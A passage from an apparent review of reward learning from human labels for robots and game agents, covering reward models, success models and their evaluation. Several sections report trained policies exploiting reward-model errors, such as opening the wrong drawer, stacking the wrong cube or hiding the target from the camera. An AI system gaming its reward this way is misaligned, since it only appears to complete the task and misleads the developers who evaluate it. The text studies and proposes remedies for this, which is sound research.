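The agent would have earned 1 by holding on to the duck, so dropping it on purpose leaves the agent worse off. But discounting can also penalise useful detours. Suppose the shelf is full, and taking something off it lowers the utility by 1, while putting the duck in place 20 steps later raises it by 1.5. The agent gains 0.5 without discounting, but with discounting the total is −1 + 1.5 × 0.44 = −0.34, so the agent does better by leaving the shelf alone.

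*Robo-Dopamine* (2025) analyses the same reward for robots. With discounting, this reward favours reaching a high-progress state and staying there, so an agent may prefer a safe but unfinished state to a risky attempt at finishing. The paper instead uses γU(next) − U(now), as Goyal and colleagues did in their Atari game, so that the discounted sum telescopes to γᵀU_T − U₀.

The remedy works only alongside a separate reward for completing the task, because in a long episode γᵀ is close to zero and the total is about −U₀ whatever the agent does. *Robo-Dopamine* adds a reward of 1 when the estimated progress reaches 95%. The Playhouse had no separate reward, so the utility had to define the goal as well as guide the agent towards it. As Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, the classical guarantee also requires a potential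 that stays the same over time. Developers, however, retrain a reward model when new labels arrive.

### Practising with recorded setters

The agent needed far more practice than people could provide live, so the group used setter replay, in which the agent responds to a recorded setter, as in the Playroom. The rewards came from the reward model instead of a discriminator. Training started from the cloned agent and also continued on human recordings, which discouraged the agent from drifting far from human behaviour.

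Raters gave positive marks to sensible questions, such as which ball to use, but the setter's instructions are replayed from a recording, so the agent never gets an answer and cannot learn to use one. The next instruction arrives when it did in the recording, even if the agent is still working on the last one. The agent also practises only on instructions that somebody has already typed.

To get around these limits, the researchers also tried a learned setter, as they had in the Playroom. Agents that practised with it did about as well in live play as those trained with setter replay. They did significantly worse on hard STS scenarios, but no differently on an older, easier set, presumably because the learned setter produced too few difficult requests. The researchers list producing feasible and varied instructions among the requirements that are hard for such a setter to meet.

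### How much the human reward helped

In live play, the setters judged the trained agent successful in 89% of interactions. The paper gives this as both 92% and 93% of the human solvers' rate, which implies a human rate of 96% or 97%. The trained agent also finished faster than the cloned agent, especially when it had to do something instead of answering a question.

On the scripted positioning test, cloning stopped improving after about 700,000 training updates, and adding the human reward roughly doubled the success rate. The agent trained with the reward has 71 million parameters and outperformed a cloned agent with 165 million on all six scripted tests and on the STS, so adding the reward helped more than enlarging the network. The study doesn't include a cloned agent trained on extra demonstrations that took as much human time as the marks, so it can't show whether marking or demonstrating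 is the better use of that time.

The group also trained an agent with exact programmed rewards for the six scripted tasks. It did well on those tasks but poorly on the STS. For this study, the STS consisted of 162 scenarios from episodes in which setters had tried to challenge the agent, with requests such as "Bring me 2 water swimming objects". The researchers presume the agent trained on programmed rewards could not generalise to the variety of things people ask for.

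This result is the most direct comparison of programmed and human reward in DeepMind's studies, but the two agents also practised different tasks. The agent with programmed rewards trained on a handful of sentence patterns, while the other trained on thousands of people's requests. The experiment shows that exact rewards for a narrow set of tasks don't prepare an agent for open-ended instructions, but not that human labels would work better than programmed rewards on instructions a program can score.

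The method of turning marks into rewards also affected performance. An alternative, the autoregressive model, predicts at each step whether a rater would place a positive mark, a negative mark or none. The program then draws a mark from these probabilities and uses +1, −1 or 0 as the reward. Agents trained this way improved on cloning but did significantly worse on the STS than those trained with the utility. One possible reason is that raters click slightly early or late, and the autoregressive model has to predict the exact step, while the utility model only uses the fact that the mark fell between two moments. The autoregressive model's rewards also do not telescope, so if it misses a single drop, the agent can collect the reward for a pick-up twice.

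Gains were smaller for answering questions than for moving and handling objects, in both larger and smaller networks. Abramson and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from research on chatbots. Their loss weights may have contributed to the gap. For movement, they gave reinforcement learning half the weight of imitation, but for language they gave reinforcement learning a weight of 0.1 and imitation a weight of 5. The two losses are on different scales, but imitation probably influenced what the agent typed much more than how it moved.

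### Two rounds of tower building

The researchers also tested whether new marks on an improved agent would improve it further. They chose one kind of task, building towers, and let the setters choose details such as which objects to use or where to build. People first played 55,000 episodes with the cloned agent. Raters marked the recordings, and the researchers trained a reward model and then a new agent. People played another 66,000 episodes with that agent, and the researchers updated the reward model with both the old and new marks before training a second agent.

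Each round produced an agent that scored higher on an STS made for this task, and the second agent outscored ordinary human players. Ordinary players did much worse than experts on the earlier STS, however, so an agent can beat the human average without building better towers than a person who is trying hard.

The two rounds used 121,000 annotated episodes, a third as many as in the main dataset, for a single kind of task. The second reward model had more than twice as much data as the first, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of marking newer behaviour from that of having more marks. A preliminary trial of naming objects seems to have worked less well. The paper's sentence about this trial is incomplete, but links it to the smaller gains on questions.

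### Reward models that fail on new behaviour

Abramson and colleagues call their reward model local. Such a model becomes a problem during practice, when the agent moves away from the behaviour that raters judged and towards whatever the model scores highly, including behaviour it scores highly by mistake. In the robot experiments of Cabi and colleagues, early agents often exploited "delusions", the researchers' term for cases where the reward model gave high scores to undesired behaviour. A rater then sketched rewards for some of these episodes, and the researchers retrained the model. They usually needed two or three rounds per task.

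Correcting the model while the robot is learning can keep each round of annotation small. Researchers teaching a robot to insert a USB key started with 100 sketched demonstrations. A rater added about 65 sketches during training, and the robot exceeded 80% success within eight hours. The task never changed, so the rater had much less new behaviour to cover than a Playhouse agent can produce.

A developer can also look for the reward model's errors before the agent finds them. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022), a contractor first drew 500 sketches of short segments in eight hours. The researchers then used a network that predicts how the simulated world will change to generate 200 more sequences with very high or very low predicted rewards. The contractor sketched these in two hours. These sequences are a sensible choice because an agent in training will seek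 out high predicted rewards.

*Robo-Dopamine* detects when its reward model may be unreliable by comparing two estimates of progress, one made from the starting scene and the other from a picture of the goal. The estimates agree in familiar situations but tend to diverge in new ones, and the program largely ignores them when they diverge. This prevents some false rewards, but it gives the agent no guidance in a new situation until someone labels it.

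### Measuring setbacks

Raters may avoid some short-sighted marks if they watch the whole attempt first. *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026) has annotators do this before they divide the attempt into stretches of rising and falling progress. Someone who knows how the attempt ends can see that an earlier step, such as clearing a shelf, helped.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ARM*, use labels that closely resemble the Playhouse marks. A person looks at two moments a fixed interval apart and chooses between progress, regress and no change. Raters choose "no change" deliberately, whereas a missing mark in the Playhouse could also mean that the rater overlooked something. The researchers trained a reward model on these labels and used it to give more weight to useful actions when a robot imitated recordings of towel folding. The robot succeeded in 99.4% of attempts, compared with 62.1% for plain cloning.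 Part of the gain came from a new weighting formula. With an existing formula, the robot succeeded in 92.3% of attempts, compared with 78.5% when the reward model was trained on the boundaries between subtasks.

Direction labels alone do not measure how much progress a robot has lost. For *Event2Reward*, Nie and colleagues trained one model further on relations alone. It ordered moments correctly more often than their other versions did, but its estimates varied by only 0.002 within an episode, on a scale from 0 to 1, so its rewards were tiny. Adding the elapsed-time labels from successful episodes restored the spread of the estimates.

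Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Grana*, combine two kinds of label. Annotators mark where each subtask ends, and also the intervals in which the robot works poorly or loses progress. For example, if a robot assembling a model aeroplane has completed six of nine steps and is halfway through inserting a screw, its progress is 6.5/9. If it drops the screw, progress falls to 6/9, because the first six steps are still complete. If annotators marked only lost progress, a program might reset the whole task to zero or subtract too little.

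The researchers measured the effort with 12 annotators and 100 robot episodes. Two reviewers checked whether each annotation followed the rules.

| What annotators provided | Minutes per minute of video | Accepted without revision |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical progress values | 2.6 | 76% |
| Intervals of poor work or lost progress | 1.4 | 90% |
| Subtask boundaries | 1.1 | 96% |
| Boundaries and intervals | 1.5 | 90% |

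Boundaries were the quickest for Cao and colleagues' annotators to mark, which seems to contradict Mao and colleagues, whose annotators labelled 250 samples per shift with the three choices but only 100 with subtask boundaries. The results may differ because Mao and colleagues' annotators classified pairs of moments that were already fixed, while Cao and colleagues' annotators had to locate the start and end of every interval themselves. In *HELP* (2026), software proposes moments based on the movement of the arm and gripper, and annotators correct them.

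Cao and colleagues' method needs a list of subtasks for every task. The list is obvious for an aeroplane kit, but in the Playhouse a person or program would have to break every new instruction into steps.

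## Success models trained on human verdicts

A success model is a network that takes the video of an episode and the instruction, and predicts whether a human rater would call the attempt a success. It does not need a list of subtasks. Developers use success models to compare agents, to choose recordings for imitation, or to supply the reward in reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is the most demanding use, because the policy changes its behaviour in response to the model's mistakes.

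### An early model of the Playroom raters

For *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, the DeepMind group trained an evaluation model on its raters' verdicts about human players. The main results cover instructions to do something, such as lifting a duck. The model takes the instruction and selected frames from the solver's view, and estimates the probability that the episode succeeded. Like LOReL's classifier, it is trained with a cross-entropy loss, but its targets are the raters' verdicts.

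Human players succeeded in 93% of these episodes, so the researchers balanced successes and failures within each training batch. They also added the language-matching loss from the agent's own training, but applied it to the video of a whole successful episode instead of a single image. Without this loss, the model could do fairly well by recognising purposeful movement, regardless of what the setter had asked for. Adding it improved the validation score by 3.38%.

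The finished model reached a balanced accuracy of 82% on human validation episodes, but only 62% on episodes by the best Playroom agent. This drop is unsurprising, since the model was trained only on verdicts about human episodes. The researchers used some agents' episodes, but only to choose between versions of the model. Raters reach about 90%, which is roughly the most that a model of their verdicts can achieve.

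Even so, the model was good at comparing agents. The share of each agent's episodes that it classed as successful closely matched the raters' figure, with an R² of 0.923 and a trend line near the diagonal. The agents varied widely in ability, which makes a high R² easier to reach, but such good predictions still seem hard to reconcile with 62% accuracy on single episodes.

The explanation is that errors in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose an agent succeeds in 570 of 1,000 episodes, about the best agent's rate. The following split gives a balanced accuracy of 62%:

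| | Model predicts success | Model predicts failure |
|---|---|---|
| 570 real successes | 386 | 184 |
| 430 real failures | 184 | 246 |

The model predicts 570 successes, which matches the actual total. But only 68% of the episodes it accepts succeeded, hardly better than the 57% in a random selection. Its label for a single episode carries about 0.045 bits of information about the outcome, a tenth as much as a verdict from a rater with a 12% error rate.

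Used as a reward, these predictions would average 0.68 for a success and 0.43 for a failure. If the errors were random, the agent would still earn more by succeeding, but it would need far more practice to learn that. But a network's errors are seldom random, because it gives similar scores to similar behaviour. An agent can therefore raise its reward by failing more often in ways the model scores highly, and the errors no longer cancel. The DeepMind group hoped to eventually optimise agents directly against such a model, but for that purpose its accuracy on single episodes matters more than its R².

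### Asking a vision-language model

Du and colleagues replaced the purpose-built network with Flamingo, a DeepMind vision-language model with three billion parameters. Their method, SuccessVQA, turns each verdict into questions about short clips. The researchers first combine the raters' verdicts and marked moments of success. A program then cuts the recording into clips of about seven seconds, keeps eight frames of each, and attaches a question such as "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?" The correct answer is "yes" if the clip ends after the moment of success and nothing has undone the task since. Training changes only the parts of Flamingo that process images, not its language model.

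In the simulated household, the researchers counted an episode as a success if the model answered "yes" for any of its clips. This rule gives longer episodes more chances of a false "yes". If the model wrongly accepts 5% of clips and its errors are independent, it would accept 14% of failed episodes with three clips and 40% of those with ten.

The training data consisted of 546,887 recordings from the Standardised Test Suite and from human play. The table compares the balanced accuracy of Flamingo with that of a model built specially for this household.

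| Test episodes | Purpose-built model | Fine-tuned Flamingo |
|---|---|---|
| New episodes like those in training | 80.6% | 83.4% |
| New agents, familiar tasks | 85.4% | 85.0% |
| New agents, new tasks | 49.9% | 59.3% |

On familiar tasks, both models came close to the raters' score of about 88%. Their scores did not drop with new agents, probably because, unlike the 2020 model, they had trained on verdicts about many agents. Their scores did drop on new tasks, such as hitting a candle with a pillow, when the word "hit" had never appeared in training. The purpose-built model did no better than chance on such tasks, and Flamingo did slightly better.

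Flamingo's pretraining helped more when the surroundings changed. In a second experiment, operators recorded 101,789 demonstrations of a robot arm inserting and removing gears of three sizes, and annotators labelled every recording for all six tasks. The researchers compared Flamingo with a separate image classifier built for each task. With the usual camera, the classifiers scored 97% to 99% and Flamingo 82% to 96%. Both ranges overstate performance because the test set included all the training episodes. When the researchers switched to a camera behind the basket, the classifiers fell to between 51% and 86%, while Flamingo scored between 76% and 91%. Extra objects in the basket lowered the classifiers' scores by 4 to 27 percentage points and Flamingo's by at most 4.5.

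Du and colleagues also tested whether the difference in accuracy affected a trained robot. They trained a policy to imitate only the demonstrations that a model classed as successful. In 100 attempts to insert the large gear, the policy succeeded 30% of the time with Flamingo's selection and 33% with the classifier's, a difference well within chance. The test also provides little evidence about reinforcement learning, because skilled operators had recorded all the demonstrations and the model only chose among them. The policy could not try new behaviour during training and learn actions that the model wrongly accepted.

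The third experiment used first-person videos of people doing everyday jobs such as washing dishes. Annotators had already marked the moment when an object's state changed. The researchers treated that moment as success and the earlier part of the clip as failure. Flamingo reached 99% on its training videos but only 62% on new ones, so it had largely memorised them. In 2023, then, a success model could replace raters on tasks for which they had already labelled many attempts, but not yet on unfamiliar requests.

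### Reward models for many robots

More recent projects try to build one model for many robots and tasks. Two surveys sort these models by what they predict. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, separate models that estimate success or completion, such as SuccessVQA and RoboReward, from those that estimate progress directly, such as Robometer. They warn that a reward can improve a policy without measuring progress faithfully, and that an accurate estimate of progress may be unsuitable for controlling a robot. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, cover 114 methods and classify Robometer as a hybrid because it predicts progress, success and which of two attempts is better.

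*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) scores a whole episode from 1, for no relevant change, to 5, for a perfect result. The researchers chose this scale after training one network to predict success and others to predict progress, then using each as a reward for simulated robots. The robots learned faster from predicted progress than from predicted success, and five levels worked about as well as a continuous scale. The researchers preferred the five levels because people can apply them more consistently.

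Most public robot recordings are successful demonstrations, so a model trained on them would have few examples of low scores. Lee and colleagues created failures from successful videos in two ways. In the first, language models invent other instructions for the same video. If a robot puts a pepper in a pot, the video gets partial credit for an instruction to put the pepper on a shelf, and none for an instruction to clean the pot. In the second, a program cuts the video off before the task is finished. A vision-language model rejects examples whose score does not match the written criteria.

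The training set contains 45,072 scored examples, less than a tenth of the number of SuccessVQA's household recordings. Its human judgements come mainly from the RoboArena evaluations, in which evaluators scored real attempts from 0 to 100. Successful demonstrations all get a 5, and models score the altered examples. People had a larger role in the test set. An annotator checked every example, and the researchers discarded those whose score seemed unjustified, then chose 2,831 of the rest. The test is probably easier than judging ordinary episodes, because confirming a proposed score is easier than choosing one and this procedure removes disputed cases.

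The larger RoboReward model, with eight billion parameters, missed the correct score by 0.67 levels on average, and by 0.77 on the RoboArena episodes. The best general-purpose model in the comparison, GPT-5 mini, missed by 0.69 on average and by 0.86 on RoboArena. These averages don't show how serious the individual errors are. A model would also have an average error of 0.67 if it scored five out of six episodes exactly right and gave full marks to a complete failure in the sixth.

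Removing the artificial failures from the training set raised the average error of a smaller RoboReward model from 0.85 to 1.45. Its error on the RoboArena episodes hardly changed, because the training set still included the natural failures from RoboArena. Training on human scores from one robot platform therefore did not teach the model to recognise failures on others.

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, used far more data, over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot and from people. For an expert demonstration with T frames, frame t gets the progress label t/T. That rule makes no sense for a failed attempt, in which progress may rise and fall, so the model learns about failures through comparisons. During training it receives two videos and an instruction, and predicts which video fulfils the instruction better. No one had to compare the videos by hand. The program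 uses one of three rules:

- A successful attempt is better than a failed one at the same task, and a higher existing progress score beats a lower one.
- A video of the requested task is better than a video of another task.
- A video played forwards is better than the same video with part of it reversed.

The human contribution is mostly indirect. Operators recorded the demonstrations, and the source datasets already separated expert recordings from failures or included progress scores. Because operators sometimes keep recording after they finish, the researchers also looked at ten recordings from each source to see when the task actually ended.

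To test Robometer, the researchers collected 976 new recordings at three institutions and ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task. They measured how well the model's ranking agreed with theirs using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the model orders every pair correctly and −1 if it reverses every pair. Robometer scored 0.64 in the paper's table and 0.66 in its text, while the two RoboReward models scored 0.50 and 0.47. Robometer's method reached 0.55 when trained on RoboReward's data, so its advantage over RoboReward came partly from the method and partly from the larger dataset. Training on progress labels alone gave 0.31. Adding comparisons between successful recordings raised this to 0.54, and adding real failures raised it to 0.64.

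Robometer also helped a robot arm improve through practice. Starting from a policy that succeeded in 20% of attempts at a simple task, training with Robometer's reward raised success to 85% in at most 45 minutes, compared with 55% for the smaller RoboReward model. On a two-stage task, success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and did not improve with RoboReward. Robometer was also used to determine when an attempt had succeeded, so people only had to reset the scene. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues explain that RoboReward often gave the top score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake.

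### How current models compare with people's labels

In November 2026, Liang, Lin and colleagues tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of robots attempting 52 real tasks. Learned policies controlled the robots throughout, so the failures were natural. Annotators went through each attempt frame by frame and marked when the robot completed part of the task, failed at it, or undid something it had achieved. The table shows some of the results for single-camera input. The second column gives Kendall's τ for the final outcomes, and the last two cover one-second steps in which the robot lost progress.

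| Evaluator | Ranking of final outcomes | Losses of progress recognised | Reported losses that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.695 | 24% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.646 | 24% | 70% |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.572 | 47% | 17% |
| Robometer | 0.473 | 26% | 18% |
| RoboReward, smaller model | 0.314 | 4% | 21% |

The general-purpose models, which received the whole sequence of frames, ranked finished attempts better than the specialised models did. Lee and colleagues had found the opposite with older models and an easier test. Even the specialised models are useful for filtering. The tenth of attempts that Robometer or RoboReward scored highest contained about twice as many complete successes as a random tenth.

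None of the evaluators tracks losses of progress reliably. When GPT-6.1 Sol reports a loss, it is usually right, but it misses three quarters of all losses. Flora-Rewarder detects nearly half but raises many false alarms. Errors that look like progress are especially hard to detect. General-purpose models often detect when a robot drops an object but seldom when it puts the object in the wrong place, and Robometer detects at most half of those misplacements.

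Earlier tests made the models look better partly because they checked whether the score rises over the course of a successful video. A score based only on elapsed time would pass that test perfectly. Liang, Lin and colleagues also found that none of the evaluators could indicate when the camera showed too little to judge, and many still indicated progress when the task was out of view. Human raters can report that their view is blocked, for example when a hand hides the ball.

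### Training on people's own verdicts

Some robots still learn directly from human verdicts, without a success model. In some of Lee and colleagues' runs, a person watched a robot arm practise and gave a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. In the other runs, RoboReward or Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 supplied a score from 1 to 5. The robot started from the same policy each time and practised for 6,000 steps. The researchers then tested it in 20 trials per task.

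| Source of reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward, larger model | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Human verdicts worked best on both tasks. With 20 trials, their lead over RoboReward could be due to chance, but their lead over Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 is too large for that. Since an attempt lasted at most 70 steps, the person had to judge at least 86 attempts per task. That is a modest number for a single drawer, but the total grows with every new task.

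Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, uses success labels for longer jobs. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that folds laundry, assembles cardboard boxes and makes espresso. The robot attempts a task repeatedly, and each attempt gets one label, success or failure. The paper calls this human reward feedback, although its definition of the reward does not specify who assigns the labels. A double espresso, for example, counts as a success only if the robot completes every step within 200 seconds without spilling coffee or dropping the filter holder.

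A single label at the end does not show which actions helped. The system therefore assigns a reward of −1 to every step, 0 to the last step of a success, and a large penalty to the last step of a failure. A network called the value function learns to predict the sum of the remaining rewards from the camera images and the instruction. In a successful attempt, this sum is simply minus the number of steps left. The prediction can then show whether a particular action was better than expected, a quantity called the advantage:

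A = rewards over the next N steps + V(after) − V(before).

Suppose the robot is folding a shirt and the network predicts that it needs another 3,000 steps, or one minute. After 50 steps the prediction is 2,900. The advantage is −50 − 2,900 + 3,000 = 50, so the robot has worked faster than expected. If it instead drops the shirt and the prediction rises to 4,000, the advantage is −50 − 4,000 + 3,000 = −1,050.

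The robot's policy then trains on all its attempts, including the failures, with an extra input that marks each action's advantage as positive or negative. When the robot later works by itself, the system sets this input to positive, so the policy favours actions like those that went well. In some attempts an expert takes over to correct mistakes, and the system always marks these corrections as positive. Amin and colleagues caution that taking over interrupts the robot and that even experts don't correct it consistently, so they rely on corrections for large mistakes and on practice for finer points such as speed.

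After collecting data, the researchers retrain both networks on everything gathered so far. They can repeat the cycle, but one round was often enough for a clear improvement. On the hardest tasks, the full method more than doubled the number of successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The success rates come from raters, who judged each episode by several quality criteria.

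The value function is also a learned model and can be wrong, but unlike a frozen success model, it is retrained on new labels, which limits the harm from its errors. If it overrates some way of folding a shirt, the robot will fold that way more often, labelers will mark those attempts as failures in the next round, and retraining should lower the prediction.

### When a policy learns the model's mistakes

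Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, compared three current reward models with human evaluators. All three over-rewarded behaviour that people would penalise, including unsafe contact, clumsy execution and shortcuts that only appear to complete the task. The researchers attribute this to the shortage of recorded failures, which robotics teams often filter out or do not publish. Training on even a modest amount of real data showing bad behaviour brought the models closer to people's preferences.

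*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of training a policy against such a model. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The researchers trained copies of the same policy with different rewards and checked the results against the simulator's exact record of the drawers.

| Reward used in training | Opens the middle drawer | Fails and opens the upper drawer instead |
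|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Exact signal from the simulator | 31.1% | 15.7% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% |
| RoboReward, larger model | 23.1% | 25.7% |

With either learned reward, the robot succeeded more often but also opened the wrong drawer much more often. A developer who only measured success would conclude that training had worked. The problem also occurred on a physical robot. In 120 trials per reward, policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer 24.2% of the time, compared with 10.0% for those trained on the exact signal and 8.3% for the initial policy.

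Robometer's accuracy did not reveal the problem beforehand either. Given a random success and a random failure from the initial policy's episodes, Robometer scores the success higher 85% of the time. But in most failures hardly anything happens, which makes them easy to recognise. When the failure is an attempt that opened the wrong drawer, the figure falls to 54%, barely better than chance. Such attempts make up only 17% of the failures, so they have little effect on the overall figure.

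To explain why both outcomes become more common, Luo and colleagues use a standard result about reinforcement learning with a penalty for straying from the initial policy π₀. The best policy under that penalty is

π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) e^(r(τ)/β),

where r(τ) is the model's score for the episode and β is the strength of the penalty. Training multiplies the probability of each episode by a factor that grows with its score. With a strong penalty, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average for all the episodes it could replace. It does not have to score higher than a success.

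Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64 and wrong-drawer attempts 0.61, while the average over all episodes was 0.32. The remaining failures must have averaged about 0.18. If every episode had the average score for its outcome and β were 0.5, the formula would raise the share of successes from 17% to 30% and that of wrong-drawer attempts from 14% to 23%. These figures are close to the measured 27% and 25%, even though the calculation ignores differences between episodes with the same outcome.

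A stacking task produced a more extreme case. The robot had to put a bright red cube on a block, with a similar cube nearby. The initial policy chose a cube by its position, and Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from one of the two positions, regardless of which cube it was. When the wrong cube was in that position, training raised wrong stacks from 20% to 69%. When the researchers swapped the cubes, the same training eliminated wrong stacks and raised success to 88%, so a test of only this second arrangement would not have revealed the problem.

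These results seem to conflict with those of Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, whose robot learned to stop moving the wrong object when trained with Robometer. The difference may come from how the instruction identifies the object. Robometer can often distinguish tasks that involve different kinds of object, but the drawers look alike and differ only in position. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to episodes in which the robot had opened the middle one.

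Robometer's usual training method, in which the model also determines when an attempt has succeeded, had the same problem. In one set of drawer episodes, this success test accepted 89% of wrong-drawer attempts and only 73% of real successes. Training more cautiously did not help, because wrong-drawer attempts kept increasing as the policy moved away from its starting point.

One repair that worked removes the reward for moving other objects. After each simulated attempt, a program returns every object the instruction does not name to its starting position, renders the images again and gives them to Robometer. An attempt that opened the upper drawer then looks as if nothing happened. With this change, training raised success to 31.3% and left wrong-drawer attempts at 16.0%, about the same as with the exact signal. The repair needs no labels, but it requires a simulator that can reset objects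 individually. Policies trained this way also worked on the physical robot, where they opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials.

Another remedy is to train a success model on outcomes of the task the robot is practising. Luo and colleagues did this with simulator labels. Their model gave wrong-drawer attempts below-average scores, and a policy trained with it succeeded more often but did not open the wrong drawer more often. Human verdicts could replace the simulator labels on a physical robot, provided raters checked which drawer had moved.

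People can also test a reward model before training begins by watching one batch of the initial policy's attempts and sorting them into successes, actions on the wrong object, and other failures. If the model gives wrong-object attempts a higher average score than the attempts they could replace, training will probably make wrong-object attempts more common. This rule was correct in all nine of the researchers' studies, and in seven of those the researchers made the prediction before training. It required 120 to 512 attempts, few enough to label by hand, whereas a single training run produced 5,040.

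The test covers only mistakes that occur in the first batch and that the labeller has been told to look for. Luo and colleagues note that training creates new behaviour, so a trick like the simulated hand hovering in front of the ball might not appear until later.

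## Getting more training out of each human label

People could keep labelling images while the robot practises, to catch mistakes that appear only during training. But a robot records thousands of images in an hour or two, far more than anyone can judge. How much the labels help therefore depends on which images the robot selects for labelling and how much the training program can infer about the rest.

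### Asking about likely successes

In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) trained a robot arm from camera images to push a mug onto a coaster, drape a cloth over a box and put a book into a gap on a shelf. For each task, a person supplied 80 images of success but no demonstrations. A classifier trained on these images estimated the probability that an image showed a success, and the logarithm of that estimate was the reward. At fixed intervals, the system picked one image from the robot's recent practice for the person to label as a success or failure.

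Singh and colleagues' system asks a person about the image that the classifier rates most likely to be a success, because a robot in training moves towards whatever scores highly. They also tried asking about the image on which the classifier was least certain, but got poor results. If the classifier gives 0.5 to a mug beside the coaster and 0.99 to a view in which the gripper hides the coaster, the second score does more harm because the robot will learn to hide the coaster. Asking about the highest-scoring cases would probably also have caught the wrong-drawer attempts in Luo and colleagues' experiment early, because Robometer gave them high scores.

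The table compares two versions of the system, with ten test trials per task.

| Task | Practice time | Questions asked | Success without questions | Success with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the mug | 90 minutes | 25 | 0% | 100% |
| Drape the cloth | 4 hours | 50 | 100% | 100% |
| Shelve the book | 3 hours | 75 | 60% | 100% |

By default, both versions use every image from the robot's practice as a negative example, much as the Playroom discriminator did with the agent's play. Because each image already counts as a failure, the person's answer changes the data only if it is "yes", which adds the image to the examples of success. The questions therefore helped by finding new successes, which matter more as the robot improves and the default mislabels more of its images. When the researchers kept the questions but dropped the default, the robot succeeded in 60% of trials with the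 mug, 100% with the cloth and none with the book.

With only ten trials, the difference on the bookshelf could be due to chance. In simulation, where the researchers repeated each training run five times, the combination of questions and default also did best at opening a door and picking up a ball.

People labelled well under 1% of the images from practice, but they had to label new images for every task. The classifier takes no instruction as input, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that it shares nothing between tasks. Unlike LOReL's classifier, it also is not given an image of the scene at the start.

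### Assuming that unlabelled episodes failed

*Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning* (Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues, 2020) applied a similar default to recordings. The dataset had about 8,000 episodes for each of four tasks, in which a simulated arm put an object into a box, inserted one, slid one or stacked a banana. The simulator, rather than a person, supplied the labels, so they contained no mistakes.

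In one set of experiments, the reward model trained on 181 to 371 episodes per task, labelled only as successful. In another, it trained on 16 to 47 successful episodes in which every time step had a label. The training program treated every step of all other episodes as a failure.

Many of those other episodes had in fact succeeded. The researchers drew the 181 to 371 labelled episodes by picking one in sixteen of the successes, which implies that at least a third of the recordings were successful. The wrong labels do less damage than one might expect. Suppose a share q of the unlabelled episodes succeeded and successes all look alike. The training loss gives labelled and unlabelled episodes equal weight, so for an image of the finished task it is lowest when the reward model outputs

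R = 1 / (1 + q).

If half the unlabelled episodes succeeded, this is 0.67. Images of unfinished tasks still get a score near zero, because they are almost always labelled as failures. The wrong labels lower the reward for success but leave it well above the reward for anything else. The calculation does not hold if the labelled episodes show only one way of doing the task, because successes that look different would all be labelled as failures.

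When an episode has a single label, the program also has to work out when the robot succeeded. Konyushkova and colleagues first assumed that success began at the same time step in every labelled episode. They then trained two models, each on half of the data, and used each model to relabel the other's half. After a few rounds, the result depended less on the initial settings.

Agents trained by behavioural cloning on the labelled successes scored between a third and two thirds as much as an agent trained with the simulator's true reward. Agents trained on the learned rewards came close to the true-reward agent's score on several tasks. With step-by-step labels, the unlabelled episodes were essential, and once the program used those episodes, eight times as many labels made almost no difference. The researchers conclude that step-by-step labels are unnecessary with 200 to 300 successful episodes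 but help when only 20 to 50 are available.

These counts exclude another 59 to 101 episodes per task that the researchers labelled to choose between versions of the reward model. For the insertion task, they used 101 episodes to choose a model, compared with 16 labelled step by step to train it.

The choice of learning algorithm also mattered. The agents above used an algorithm that imitates the recorded actions and uses the reward only to weight them. Another algorithm, D4PG, reached reasonable scores on two tasks with the true reward but failed on all four with a learned one. Konyushkova and colleagues suspect that imitation makes an agent less sensitive to errors in the reward. Their results therefore don't show that a few hundred labels are enough for an agent free to try new behaviour.

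### Comparisons that guide exploration

Human labels can also help without defining success. *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells et al., 2023) describes a method called HuGE (Human Guided Exploration), in which people choose which of two situations the robot has reached is closer to the goal. A network learns from these choices to estimate a distance d(s, g) from a situation s to the goal g. The training uses the Bradley-Terry model, as it did for DeepMind's utility.

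The robot doesn't receive this distance as a reward. Instead, the program uses it to decide where to explore next, choosing each situation s that the robot has already reached with probability

p(s) = e^(−αd(s, g)) / Σ e^(−αd(s′, g)),

where the sum covers all the situations reached so far and α determines how strongly the program relies on the estimates. With α = 1, a situation whose estimated distance is smaller by 1 is 2.7 times as likely to be chosen. The robot goes there, moves at random for a while and records what happens.

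The policy then learns from the recordings alone. If the robot moved from A to B, its actions are an example of how to get from A to B, whatever goal it was pursuing. A describer relabels failed attempts in the same way, but uses sentences as goals instead of HuGE's images or positions.

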